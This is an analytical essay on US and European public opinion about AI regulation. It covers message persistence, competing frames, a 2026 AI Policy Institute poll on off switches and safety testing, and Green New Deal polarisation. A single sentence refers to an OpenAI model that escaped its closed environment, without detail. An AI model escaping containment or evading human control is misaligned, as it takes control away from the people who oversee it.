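Interest in AI may grow without increasing support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical analysis of European survey answers, found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of EU rules, but that this did not lead directly to support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought existing rules went far enough. These are correlations from one set of answers and can't establish causes. They suggest that a campaign that gets people reading about AI because of their power bills must still persuade them that current safety law is inadequate.

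Trippenbach and colleagues place more hope in legislation than in changing people's minds. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to chatbots broke in August 2025, while searches for "AI extinction" remained very low throughout. They reason that lawmakers who respond to such a tragedy might require testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, and that officials could later extend these measures to weapons or loss of control. The researchers point to environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy merged into one lasting agenda, but they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. They also concede that search data are a volatile measure of public interest.

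Their account of how this could fail is persuasive. Lawmakers might stop at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without giving any agency the ability to test a model. Companies could also campaign against the rules as a moral panic. Stone similarly argues that in Britain's debate over children's safety, AI companies gain when the focus narrows to age checks and content filters, because those don't affect their main business.

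Much therefore depends on what a law prompted by everyday harm requires. Auditing whether a chatbot discourages self-harm takes testers who understand adolescents and crisis care, while auditing whether a model can help someone culture a pathogen takes biologists, secure laboratories and access to the model before its safeguards are added. A single agency could employ both groups, but only if the first law gave it the power and budget to look beyond the harm that prompted it. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that this takes deliberate work by campaigners after the first law passes, when the parents who won it may feel that they have what they wanted.

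## How firm present support is

Nearly all the message tests on AI recorded people's views within minutes after they heard the message. A legislature may take months to pass a bill, and opponents reply during that time. Political scientists have studied how long a message's effect lasts and what happens when people also hear the other side, but on subjects such as hog farms and the enlargement of the European Union. Their results are therefore only a rough guide to how an argument about AI would hold up.

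### How quickly a message wears off

Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, ran 18 experiments in which some participants read a message, such as a news story or a research summary, before giving their views. About ten days later, participants gave their views again without rereading the message. On average, about half of the message's original effect remained.

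Fifteen of the experiments used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Coppock mostly re-ran other researchers' studies and picked several because their messages had worked strongly at first, which made it possible to measure how much the effects faded. The figure of one half therefore applies to messages that had an initial effect.

The earlier studies that Coppock reviews range from complete fading to none:

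| Message | Effect at once | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| News about political strategy in EU enlargement, on cynicism (5-point scale) | 0.44 | 0.02 after a week |
| A bill described in terms of special interests, on support for it (7-point scale) | 0.71 | 0.41 after ten days |
| Economic benefits of Bulgaria and Romania joining the EU, on support for their entry (7-point scale) | 1.1 | 0.81 after two weeks |
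| A news story for hog farm regulation instead of one against it, on support for regulation | 24.1 percentage points | 25.2 percentage points after three weeks |

The second row is less informative than it looks because only about half the participants came back, so the later figure is compatible with both no lasting effect and no fading. The third row comes from *Getting real* (Lecheler and de Vreese, 2011), an experiment with 625 people. The effect dipped after a day, rose to 1.35 after a week and then fell, which looks more like noise than steady decay.

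Some of this variation may come from the type of message. Coppock treats an opinion as a weighted sum of considerations. A frame changes how much weight people give to a consideration they already have, whereas new information adds one. Coppock expected the effects of information to last longer than those of frames, and the experiments strongly supported this.

Most people have already heard that AI might take jobs, so an advertisement about layoffs probably works mainly as a frame. But most people in Engagious' August 2026 focus groups hadn't heard that an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment. If Coppock is right, that story should stay with people longer than the advertisement, although a single focus group session can't confirm this.

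### When opponents answer

Coppock's model also helps explain why a frame that works on its own can have no effect once opponents reply. Suppose a voter has two thoughts about a law requiring AI developers to be able to shut their models down. The law might prevent a disaster (+10), and it might help China (−10). The voter gives the first thought a weight of 0.5 and the second 0.2, so the total is 5 − 2 = 3, or mild support.

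An advertisement about disasters raises the first weight to 0.8 and the total to 6. The industry then runs an advertisement about China that raises the second weight to 0.5. The total returns to its starting value, 8 − 5 = 3, even though each advertisement had its intended effect.

If ten days pass between the two advertisements, the weight on disaster may have fallen from 0.8 to 0.6 by the time the voter hears about China. The total is then 6 − 5 = 1, lower than before anyone advertised. The first advertisement still helped a little, because without it the total would have been 0, but the side that advertised last gained more.

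The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman did the best-known experiments on competing frames. In their 2007 work, people read arguments about whether a city should limit its growth and whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. Opposing arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out. A strong argument beat a weak one even when people met the weak one more often, so a campaign can't count on repetition to overcome a good objection.

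A 2010 study presented opposing messages days or weeks apart. Most people leaned towards the message they had heard last, because the earlier one had faded. But people who form a judgement while taking in a message, and later remember that judgement, tended to keep their first opinion when the opposing message arrived. Hearing an argument early therefore protects an opinion mainly among people who formed a judgement when they heard it. Someone who half-hears an argument about AI while thinking about the price of food probably hasn't formed one.

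*What a Difference a Day Makes?*, by Lecheler and de Vreese, found the same advantage for the latest frame in an experiment with 1,324 people. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a review of studies that followed people over time, found that most reported effects lasting beyond the first exposure, but how long they lasted depended heavily on whether people also saw competing frames. The review also found little research on how long framing affects behaviour, which matters more than opinion to a campaign that wants people to call their senators.

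Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (*Dynamic Persuasion*, 2025) tested persuasion on a subject closer to AI, the breakup of large technology companies. In July 2021 they showed people material supporting a breakup in MSNBC's format, material opposing it in Fox News's format, or material about food. They asked for people's views immediately and a week later. Some effects clearly lasted, but the evidence that others did was only suggestive. In the version with articles, only 1,487 of 3,816 participants returned for the second survey.

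The team chose issues that divided politicians within each party, because they expected people to be more open to persuasion on these than on subjects where opinion has hardened. AI regulation now divides both parties in this way. Republicans have led the effort to override state AI laws, but Feiner's *AI backlash is coming for elections* reports disagreement within both parties. Support for AI rules may therefore be easier both to win and to lose than support on an older partisan issue.

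A campaign could repeat its message to counter decay, but researchers disagree about how well this works. In *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, repetition did not systematically strengthen a frame's effect, though it could when the two exposures were close together. Lecheler and Keer, with 296 participants, found that repetition produced stronger and longer-lasting effects over as much as six weeks. Baum and colleagues concluded, after an experiment that began with 7,385 people, that isolating the cumulative effect would take a sample too large to be practical, so Lecheler and Keer's much smaller study is unlikely to have settled the question.

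Six weeks is a long follow-up for this research. Experiments of that length can show that a message has lost its effect before a bill reaches a vote, but they can't show that support will last for years.

### A survey with objections attached

The most detailed recent survey on catastrophic-risk rules is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). On June 10 and 11, 2026, the institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters from online opt-in panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys. It weighted the answers by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. The margin of error for the whole sample is ±4.2 percentage points.

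Many of its questions made people choose between two policies and stated the main objection to each. This is a harder test of support than asking whether people like a policy. The central question described mandatory standards requiring companies to build in protections that stop their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. Respondents preferred these standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66 per cent to 21.

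When voters were not offered standards, they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. So at least 42 per cent of voters chose the ban over no rules but not over standards. The institute interprets this as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a wish for prohibition, which seems right. It also suggests that campaigners for a pause may overstate their support when they cite polls in which the only other choice is to do nothing.

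The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways:

| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
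| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| Support or oppose a formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Support or oppose federal national-security testing | 59% | 23% |

The institute presents this range, from 59 to 78 per cent, as evidence that support survives changes of wording. But the questions describe different policies, so wording alone doesn't explain the gap between the top and bottom rows. The more useful result is that support for oversight never fell below 59 per cent and always led by at least five to two.

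The 78 per cent figure is probably the least useful for predicting a real legislative fight, because the alternative was no regulation, with users bearing all responsibility for illegal activity. An AI company lobbying Congress is more likely to propose voluntary testing or industry-written standards. Against those alternatives, support for oversight fell to 65 and 62 per cent. Those are still large leads, though only 50 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review.

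Three other questions asked people whether they agreed with a statement. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84 per cent that Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 per cent that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements put to them, and these mentioned no drawbacks or objections. The off-switch question also did not define the switch, which could mean cutting customers' access to a model, withholding the specialised chips it needs, or turning off the power to a data center. Opponents of a real bill would attack whichever version it contained.

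The institute calls its work independent research, but it also advocates regulating AI. It wrote the questions, reviewed them internally and chose the objections. A company might have chosen different objections or worded them better. In 2023 the institute paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its earlier questions, and the answers were similar. That is good evidence that the institute's panels aren't badly skewed, but it doesn't test the wording, because YouGov used the same words.

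The answers to the question on state laws can be grouped in two ways. Sixteen per cent of respondents would bar states from regulating AI, 50 per cent would let states regulate it until Congress passes a federal law, and 20 per cent would let them continue indefinitely. The institute adds the last two groups and says that 70 per cent want states to keep some authority. A supporter of preemption could add the first two and say that 66 per cent accept an end to state rules once Congress has acted. The survey is good evidence that the public opposes blocking the states while Congress does nothing, but weak evidence that it opposes a deal that replaces state laws with federal standards.

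### Small gaps between the parties

Issue polarisation on these measures is low. Mandatory safety testing before release was supported by 72 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans. The off switch was supported by 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans, and 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The widest gap was 11 points, on export controls on AI software and hardware, which 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported.

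Which party was more favourable depended on the measure. Republicans were more likely to favour national-security testing (65 per cent to 56) and cybersecurity requirements for developers (71 to 65). Democrats were more likely to favour government-led standards (67 to 61) and coordinating standards with allies (55 to 49). Coordination with allies therefore fell just short of a majority among Republicans, which is a problem for anyone who thinks controlling advanced AI will take an international agreement.

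The survey included only about 339 Republicans. If the number of Democrats was similar, a gap of less than roughly ten points could plausibly be due to chance. The five-point gap on the off switch is therefore consistent with no real gap, or with one of ten points or more. The evidence for low polarisation comes from the whole list, where most of the gaps are small and neither party is consistently more supportive.

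The institute measured the five-point gap in June 2026, when few voters had seen party leaders take opposite sides on an off switch. It asked about policies without naming a sponsor, so respondents had no party cue to go on.

Age divided people more than party did. Among people aged 65 and over, 73 per cent were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth, against 41 per cent of those aged 18 to 34. In the youngest group, 74 per cent supported the off switch. Concern will fall as younger voters replace older ones if people keep their current views, but not if they become more cautious with age. A single survey can't show which is happening.

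### Softer support for banning data centers

The institute also asked about building a data center in the respondent's area. Given a choice between a center with no AI-specific rules and no center, 57 per cent chose no center and 21 per cent chose the unregulated one. When the center came with rules for its AI systems, the share choosing no center fell by a third, to 38 per cent, and 47 per cent chose the center.

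The regulated option is a small bundle, combining rules on safety, security, transparency and protection against extreme risks with job protections such as retraining. Few other survey questions combine rules on catastrophic risk with help for workers. But the institute didn't offer the regulated option without the job protections, so nobody can tell how many of the 47 per cent chose it because of them.

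The option's rules about AI systems also did not address electricity bills, water or noise, which are much of what neighbours complain about. Some of the 38 per cent who still wanted a ban may have done so because of these problems, so a developer who offered to pay for new power lines might reduce support for a ban further. A campaign for a moratorium has to expect developers to make such offers to one county at a time.

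Sixty-three per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans preferred a ban to an unregulated data center. The institute adds that 72 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans accept a center with guardrails. Those figures must come from a question that asked voters to choose between regulated and unregulated centers, because only 47 per cent of all voters chose a regulated center over a ban. Voters who would rather have no data center could still have picked the regulated one in that question.

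These results complicate bundling advocates' plan to build a safety majority on opposition to data centers. The shutdown rule had more support than the ban, and support for the ban fell as soon as respondents saw a compromise. Opposition to data centers might still add people who care a great deal, which the shutdown rule lacks.

### What voters think about unprompted

The institute found that 74 per cent of voters expect AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without caring much about AI themselves. To measure salience, pollsters usually ask an open question about the country's problems or give people a list to rank.

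In early 2026 the polling firm Ipsos found the same mismatch between agreement and attention. Feiner reports that more than 60 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats agreed that government should regulate AI for economic stability and public safety, and that AI development should slow down. But Alec Tyson of Ipsos said that when people are asked what is on their mind, AI and data centers "aren't rising to the top of the list". The economy and immigration took up most of the attention, and Tyson thought that only an acute concern could break through.

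Tyson spoke months before the November 2026 midterms, and AI's ranking may have risen since. Brad Carson, whose groups back candidates who favour AI safeguards, told Feiner that pollsters had never seen an issue climb faster. Carson also said people who don't mention AI become very concerned once an interviewer raises it together with prices or jobs.

Carson has an interest in saying so, but the remark fairly describes what bundlers hope for. It also has a weakness as evidence, because an interviewer who mentions AI and then layoffs has already reminded respondents of the link between them. Outside a survey, the campaign has to pay for that reminder, and Coppock's results suggest much of its effect will be gone in ten days.

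A change in people's own lives, such as losing a job, could raise their concern about AI more than an advertisement would. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, expects job losses to make AI a higher priority for voters. His group had by then counted more than 110,000 American layoffs attributed to AI, including 30,000 at Oracle. But if AI becomes more important to voters this way, they will care about unemployment first, and may want a remedy for that before an off switch.

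### From a survey to a campaign

In a forced choice, most people who had never thought about AI testing still chose it after reading that it might slow innovation. This is good evidence that support doesn't collapse the first time people hear a counter-argument. The results also show which objections work best. Voluntary review drew nearly three times as much support as no regulation, so it is the obvious alternative for opponents to propose first.

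In the survey, though, everyone read both sides at the same moment and at similar length. In a campaign, one side may outspend the other, or save its money for the last week, when the research on timing suggests it will count most. Both sides of the AI dispute have the money to try either. Feiner reports that Leading the Future, the main industry-backed super PAC, had raised $140 million by the spring, while Carson's Public First Action had $50 million in hand.

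The hog farm experiment gives a rough idea of how far opinion could move. People who read a story in favour of regulation were 24 points more supportive than people who read one against it. Required review of AI models was chosen by 65 per cent, so opponents would have to move about 15 points of the public away from it to bring it below half. A shift of that size seems possible if people hear only one side on a subject they know little about. If they hear both sides, much of the effect should cancel out, and the majority would probably survive. This comparison relies on a single experiment with an unusually large effect.

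The survey also had no option for respondents who would never vote on the issue. A senator can safely oppose an off switch that 86 per cent of voters want if hardly any of them choose a candidate for that reason. Carson concedes that it is hard to vote on AI when candidates haven't clearly taken different positions. Local opponents of data centers have had more success with a less popular demand. According to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, they had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by the time Feiner wrote, and 55 per cent of the politicians who publicly opposed large projects were Republicans.

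## How a policy acquires a party label

The AI Policy Institute did not tell its respondents which politicians wanted an off switch, so they judged the idea by its description. In a legislative fight, voters often learn who supports a bill before they learn what is in it. Knowing who supports a bill can split the public quickly, as it did over the Green New Deal.

A proposal typically starts out obscure. People judge it mostly by its description, so Republicans and Democrats may well both like it. Then politicians claim it or attack it, and news programmes report their positions. Voters come to associate the proposal with one party, and from then on they can infer from its name whether their side supports it. Support drops in the other party, even among people who would still like the original description.

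Coppock's weighted sum can illustrate this. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both think a shutdown law might prevent a disaster (worth +5 to each) and might help China (−2), so both mildly favour it at +3. They then learn that Democrats in Congress wrote it. If that is worth −4 to the Republican and +4 to the Democrat, their totals become −1 and +7. The average is still +3 and neither has changed their mind about disasters or China, but the Republican now opposes the law.

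People rely on party cues most when a subject is complicated or unfamiliar, as McConnell (2022) explains in *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*. In some studies, the other party's endorsement repelled people more than their own party's endorsement attracted them. A long bill on frontier AI would be complicated and unfamiliar to most voters.

### The Green New Deal, December 2018 to April 2019

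In December 2018, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities showed registered voters a paragraph (reprinted in MPR News' *Climate wind shift?*, 2018) about a plan that "some members of Congress" were proposing. The plan would produce all the country's electricity from clean sources within ten years, upgrade the grid, buildings and transport, fund green research, and train people for new jobs. Eighty-one per cent supported it, including 92 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans.

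The paragraph that respondents read used the name "Green New Deal", but 82 per cent of them had never heard of it. The pollsters warned that party loyalty had probably not yet affected the answers, because the paragraph did not mention Ocasio-Cortez or the plan's other Democratic champions.

Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced their resolution in February 2019, and the Senate blocked it in March. By April, 58 per cent of registered voters had heard at least a little about the plan, up from 17 per cent, according to Axios' *The state of the Green New Deal* (2019). Gustafson, Rosenthal and colleagues (2019), in *The development of partisan polarization over the Green New Deal*, compared the two surveys and found a sharp fall in Republican support. Pacific Standard's *Did Fox News Quash Republican Support for the Green New Deal?* gives the figures:

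| Republican voters | Support, December 2018 | Support, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 75% | 64% |
| Conservative | 57% | 32% |
| Watched Fox News more than once a week | 54% | 22% |
| Watched it less often | 71% | 56% |

Democrats barely moved. In April, 96 per cent of liberal Democrats and 88 per cent of moderate ones supported the plan.

Republicans who had heard the most about the Green New Deal were the least likely to support it. Grist's *Wait, Republicans used to like the Green New Deal* reports that only 4 per cent of those who had heard a lot about it were in favour. Conservative Republicans were also more likely than liberal Democrats to have heard a lot about it (38 per cent against 17 per cent), according to Courthouse News.

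Fox News supplied much of that publicity. In the week before the Senate vote, it ran more prime-time segments on the plan than CNN and MSNBC combined. The watchdog group Media Matters found that over half of Fox's segments in mid-February did not mention climate change. Some commentators claimed the plan would abolish aeroplanes, nuclear energy and steak.

The evidence that Fox caused the split is good but incomplete. Gustafson and colleagues found that Fox viewing still predicted opposition after they controlled for other explanations. But people choose what to watch, and frequent viewers were already less favourable in December. The team concedes that these viewers may follow politics more closely and so hear criticism from other sources. Courthouse News reports that the team recruited a new group of voters for the April survey. If so, the team did not observe individual Republicans changing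 their minds.

Regular viewing also cannot explain the whole fall. Frequent viewers were about 35 per cent of Republicans in the table. If that share stayed the same, their 32-point drop lowered total Republican support by about 11 points, and the 15-point drop among other Republicans lowered it by another 10. By this rough calculation, nearly half the loss came from Republicans who rarely or never watched the channel. They may have heard its arguments second-hand, or learned that their party opposed the plan.

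The gap outlasted the Senate vote. Marrone (2019), in *A Timeline of Public Opinion on the Green New Deal*, describes two surveys that asked how well the phrase "necessary to combat climate change" fitted the plan. In spring 2019, 53 per cent of Democrats and 10 per cent of Republicans answered "very well". By autumn both figures had risen by 12 points, so the gap was still 43 points. The question was about how people saw the plan, not whether they supported it, but the answers show no sign that the parties moved closer as news coverage shifted to other topics.

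### What the name did by itself

By 2021 the name "Green New Deal" was putting off people who did not object to the plan's contents. McConnell surveyed 1,203 residents of rural counties in eleven western states and randomly assigned each of them one of three questions. The control group rated an unnamed policy, described as a way to cut greenhouse gas emissions, provide millions of jobs and pay for infrastructure. The second group read the same description, with the policy named as the Green New Deal. The third group also read that a changing climate would leave farmers with less water, increase wildfire damage and bring more heat waves to the West.

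Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive), with 4 as neutral:

| Respondents | Policy unnamed | Named | Named, with local climate effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Republicans | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Neither, or no answer | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

Overall, the name lowered support by 0.64 points. McConnell divides this by seven, the top of the scale, and reports it as 9.1 percentage points, which does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides. The drop is equivalent to about two-thirds of respondents each moving down one step. With the local climate effects included, the loss was 0.53 points, and the difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. Drought and wildfire, which are about as concrete as climate arguments get in the rural West, did not make up for the name's effect.

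The third row, which covers people who belonged to neither party, may matter most to a campaigner. They mildly favoured the unnamed policy and mildly opposed it once they saw the name. They made up almost a quarter of the weighted sample. McConnell could not explain why they reacted nearly as strongly as Republicans.

The name does not explain most of the party gap, though. Republicans and Democrats were already 3 points apart on the unnamed policy, and the name widened the gap to 3.6. Perhaps many respondents recognised a Democratic plan from its description, or Republicans disliked what was in it. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people the survey team tried to reach took part. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but rural westerners who don't answer surveys may react differently.

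McConnell suggests that advocates may sometimes do better to discuss a policy's contents without its name. That could work in a leaflet, but in a public fight opponents will use the name themselves.

### Contents, sponsors or breadth

Republicans who turned against the Green New Deal between December and April may have been reacting to any of three changes. Voters learned who was behind the plan, conservative media attacked it, and it grew. The resolution called for more living-wage jobs, stronger collective bargaining and money for higher education, none of which appeared in the December paragraph. Critics of bundling often cite the plan as proof that a broad package drives away the other party, but its added breadth was only one of the three changes.

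Breadth alone did not put Republicans off at first, because the December version of the Green New Deal already combined clean energy with infrastructure and job training. Narrow measures could also split the parties. *Cost Sensitivity, Partisan Cues, and Support for the Green New Deal* (Benegal and Green, 2022) reports a survey from March and April 2019 that showed 2,008 Americans six separate climate policies without mentioning the Green New Deal. For each policy, respondents read which party had proposed it and an objection from the other party.

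| Policy | Proposed by | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed green jobs | Democrats | 27% | 66% |
| Renewable or zero-carbon electricity by 2050 | Democrats | 31% | 69% |
| Fund to help communities cope with extreme weather | Democrats | 25% | 66% |
| Protecting forests and wetlands | Democrats | 44% | 74% |
| Carbon fee, with the revenue paid out as dividends | Republicans | 53% | 39% |
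| Research on nuclear energy and carbon capture | Republicans | 59% | 39% |

In Benegal and Green's experiment, over half of Republicans backed a charge on carbon when they read that it was their party's idea, while most Democrats, who worry far more about climate change, did not. This is hard to explain by the policy's content alone. But all participants saw the same sponsor for each policy. Republicans may like nuclear research whoever proposes it, and Democrats had just read that their party considered the two Republican policies inadequate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of each partisan gap in support comes from the sponsor.

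Benegal and Green randomised the price, and it made little difference. Only the extreme-weather fund lost much support, about 11 points, when people saw a medium or high cost. Household energy bills mattered much more in Bergquist's experiment, perhaps because people can judge a monthly bill better than a federal budget line. When Republican politicians call a programme unaffordable, Republican voters may mainly learn that their party opposes it.

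Ganz and McElwee, in *Memo*, offer the best evidence for defenders of the Green New Deal. They polled likely voters on eleven parts of the plan, with counter-arguments, party labels and prices included, and eight parts still had more supporters than opponents. But McElwee had co-written an early version of the plan, and a policy can have more supporters than opponents nationally while the parties are deeply split over it.

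Breadth probably made the attack easier. Opponents of a bill with a dozen aims can choose the least popular one, and Fox could fill whole segments without discussing emissions. Marshall and colleagues' experiment also suggests that measures with a strong political association reduce support on the other side. But several of the most memorable attacks were on things that were not in the resolution, such as a ban on hamburgers, and opponents can invent provisions for a one-page bill too. The sponsors' identity and the other party's hostility seem sufficient to split opinion, and bundling seems to have worsened the split rather than caused it.

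Republican advocates can help counter false claims about AI policy. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* reports an experiment in which false claims made people in both parties more afraid of vaccines, and only corrections from their own party reassured them. If people respond the same way to claims about AI rules, a Democratic sponsor who denies that a shutdown law would switch off hospital software will mostly reassure Democrats.

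### Why AI had not split voters by late 2024

Hundreds of millions of people had heard of AI, but it did not follow the Green New Deal's course. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45 per cent said they would sign a petition about it. Yet parties in these countries rarely mentioned the issue in their platforms or on social media.

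The team randomly assigned the other respondents to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised growth and new jobs. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones reduced it by about 3 points.

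The statements also tended to weaken people's existing views. The pessimistic and balanced ones raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic one lowered it among pessimists. The opposite happened with the Green New Deal, where people who heard more about it moved further apart. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from the issue. Populist parties look for subjects on which voters hold strong and opposed opinions, but voters' opinions on AI were moderate. Nobody yet knows who will win or lose from AI, so parties cannot tell which voters they would be defending.

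The result is discouraging for people who want to lead with the argument about jobs. A politician's warning about layoffs made people want something done but did not make them more ready to act themselves. A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the respondents about two months later found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

The study can't show what happens when real parties take sides, because its fictitious politician had no party. The team defined polarisation as the balance between people choosing an optimistic petition and people choosing a pessimistic one, not the gap between Republicans and Democrats. They also finished fieldwork before Trump's second term, during which the American government took a strong position on AI. The statements increased polarisation among some groups, including people over 65 and those in occupations most exposed to AI. If AI reaches more occupations, polarisation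 may rise above its 2024 level.

Other researchers see the beginnings of a split. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, who asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect jobs, prices and product quality. The answers already lined up with party politics. People who saw AI as a threat wanted restrictions to prevent job losses, while optimists preferred helping workers adapt, for example through retraining. Adding a retraining fund to a shutdown rule may therefore appeal mainly to people who are not very worried about AI. That could widen the bill's support, but many bundlers have in mind a coalition of people who are frightened of AI.

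### How bills pick up old quarrels

Legislators can give an AI bill a party label before voters have heard of it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four possible triggers: how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who campaigns for the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022.

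Colorado passed two of the laws. Its bill on insurers' use of algorithms revived an old argument about regulating business, and legislators voted on party lines. A year later, a bill restricting facial recognition divided Republicans. Policing is usually a partisan subject, but this bill also covered schools, and police organisations disagreed about the technology.

An Idaho bill to increase the transparency of software that assesses defendants before trial had a Republican sponsor and won unanimous support. The bail insurance industry, which loses business when courts release more defendants without bail, helped draft it. The American Civil Liberties Union won over some sceptics by describing how the state had mishandled medical benefits with an algorithm. The sponsor presented the bill as being about technology and constitutional rights, so that it did not become another vote on criminal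 justice reform.

Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", or choosing the policy area in which a new issue will meet least resistance. Their cases complicate the argument over bundling, since joining schools to policing made Colorado's bill less partisan. What matters is which quarrels the added subject brings with it. The survey gives some idea of which subjects are safer:

| Use of AI | Democrats who said risks outweigh benefits | Republicans who said so |
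|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Policing | 51% | 18% |
| Replacing workers' labour | 30% | 18% |
| Personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

On these figures, a jobs clause would divide legislators less than limits on military AI would. Some people concerned about catastrophe also want those limits. But the survey predates ChatGPT, and only about 2 per cent of the legislators the team contacted replied.

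Both parties accepted mild requirements such as notice and consent, but Jacobson and colleagues suspect they did so for opposite reasons. Republicans may have seen a light rule as a way to approve the technology, while Democrats may have seen it as a step towards a stricter rule. Agreement on a narrow AI safety law, such as one requiring published safety frameworks, might hide the same disagreement, which would surface when somebody proposed a mandatory off switch. The team studied only bills that passed, so they could not see how often a party fight killed one.

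### What each party's voters want now

Recent polls show small party gaps in views of AI itself and larger ones in views of the government's handling of it. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, but differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it.

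ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports on a survey of 1,330 American citizens that the Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted in February and March 2026. Seventy-seven per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 24-point gap is substantial, although ScienceBlog presents the two figures as roughly equal. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of 5 points or fewer on safety testing and the off switch.

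The wording may explain much of the difference. A question about whether "the government" has done enough invites people to judge a Republican president, while a question about an off switch does not. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would have handled AI better, the parties were 65 points apart. That was the smallest gap of any subject in the survey, but immigration's was only 10 points wider. So voters already divide by party over which politician would handle AI better, even though they do not divide that way over AI policies.

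Party control of government may itself shape opinion on AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks American opinion over time, finds that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support in December 2024, just after Trump's party won the White House and Congress. It suggests, as a possible explanation, that people are happier with a powerful new technology when their own side holds power. If so, Republicans might become more cautious under a Democratic president, and some Democrats less cautious.

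Republican voters have nonetheless disagreed with their leaders on particular policies. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Mahoning Matters reported that in a poll of 1,022 voters, Republicans opposed the ban by 50 per cent to 31. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 17 Republican governors also opposed it, so voters who looked to the party for guidance would have found its leaders divided. Association with a Democratic president also had a limited effect. *What voters want on AI from Trump* describes a 2024 poll in which only 43 per cent of Republicans wanted to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, though that was 20 points more than among Democrats.

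Opinion on data centers is somewhat more partisan than opinion on safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Democrats were 14 points more likely than Republicans to prefer a local ban to an unregulated data center, a wider gap than on any of the survey's safety measures, but nearly half of Republicans still chose the ban. In Annenberg's survey, nearly half of respondents opposed new data centers in their area and 21 per cent supported them. Republicans who oppose a data center nearby may not support a national moratorium associated with Bernie Sanders, and the June survey did not mention him.

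### Where the leaders stand

The Republican Party has not given its voters a consistent signal. Its leaders twice failed to attach a ban on state AI rules to must-pass bills, and Trump then ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that these moves clarified the factional lines on AI. They also left Trump at odds with many Republican voters. Politico's *Poll* (2026) reported a May 2026 survey in which Trump voters were more optimistic about AI than Harris voters but still wary of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's AI plan, told Politico that Republican voters did not believe that having no regulation was the best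 outcome.

Trump sent differing signals on AI in the autumn of 2026. On September 14, he dismissed fears that AI could destroy humanity (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later, he set up a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

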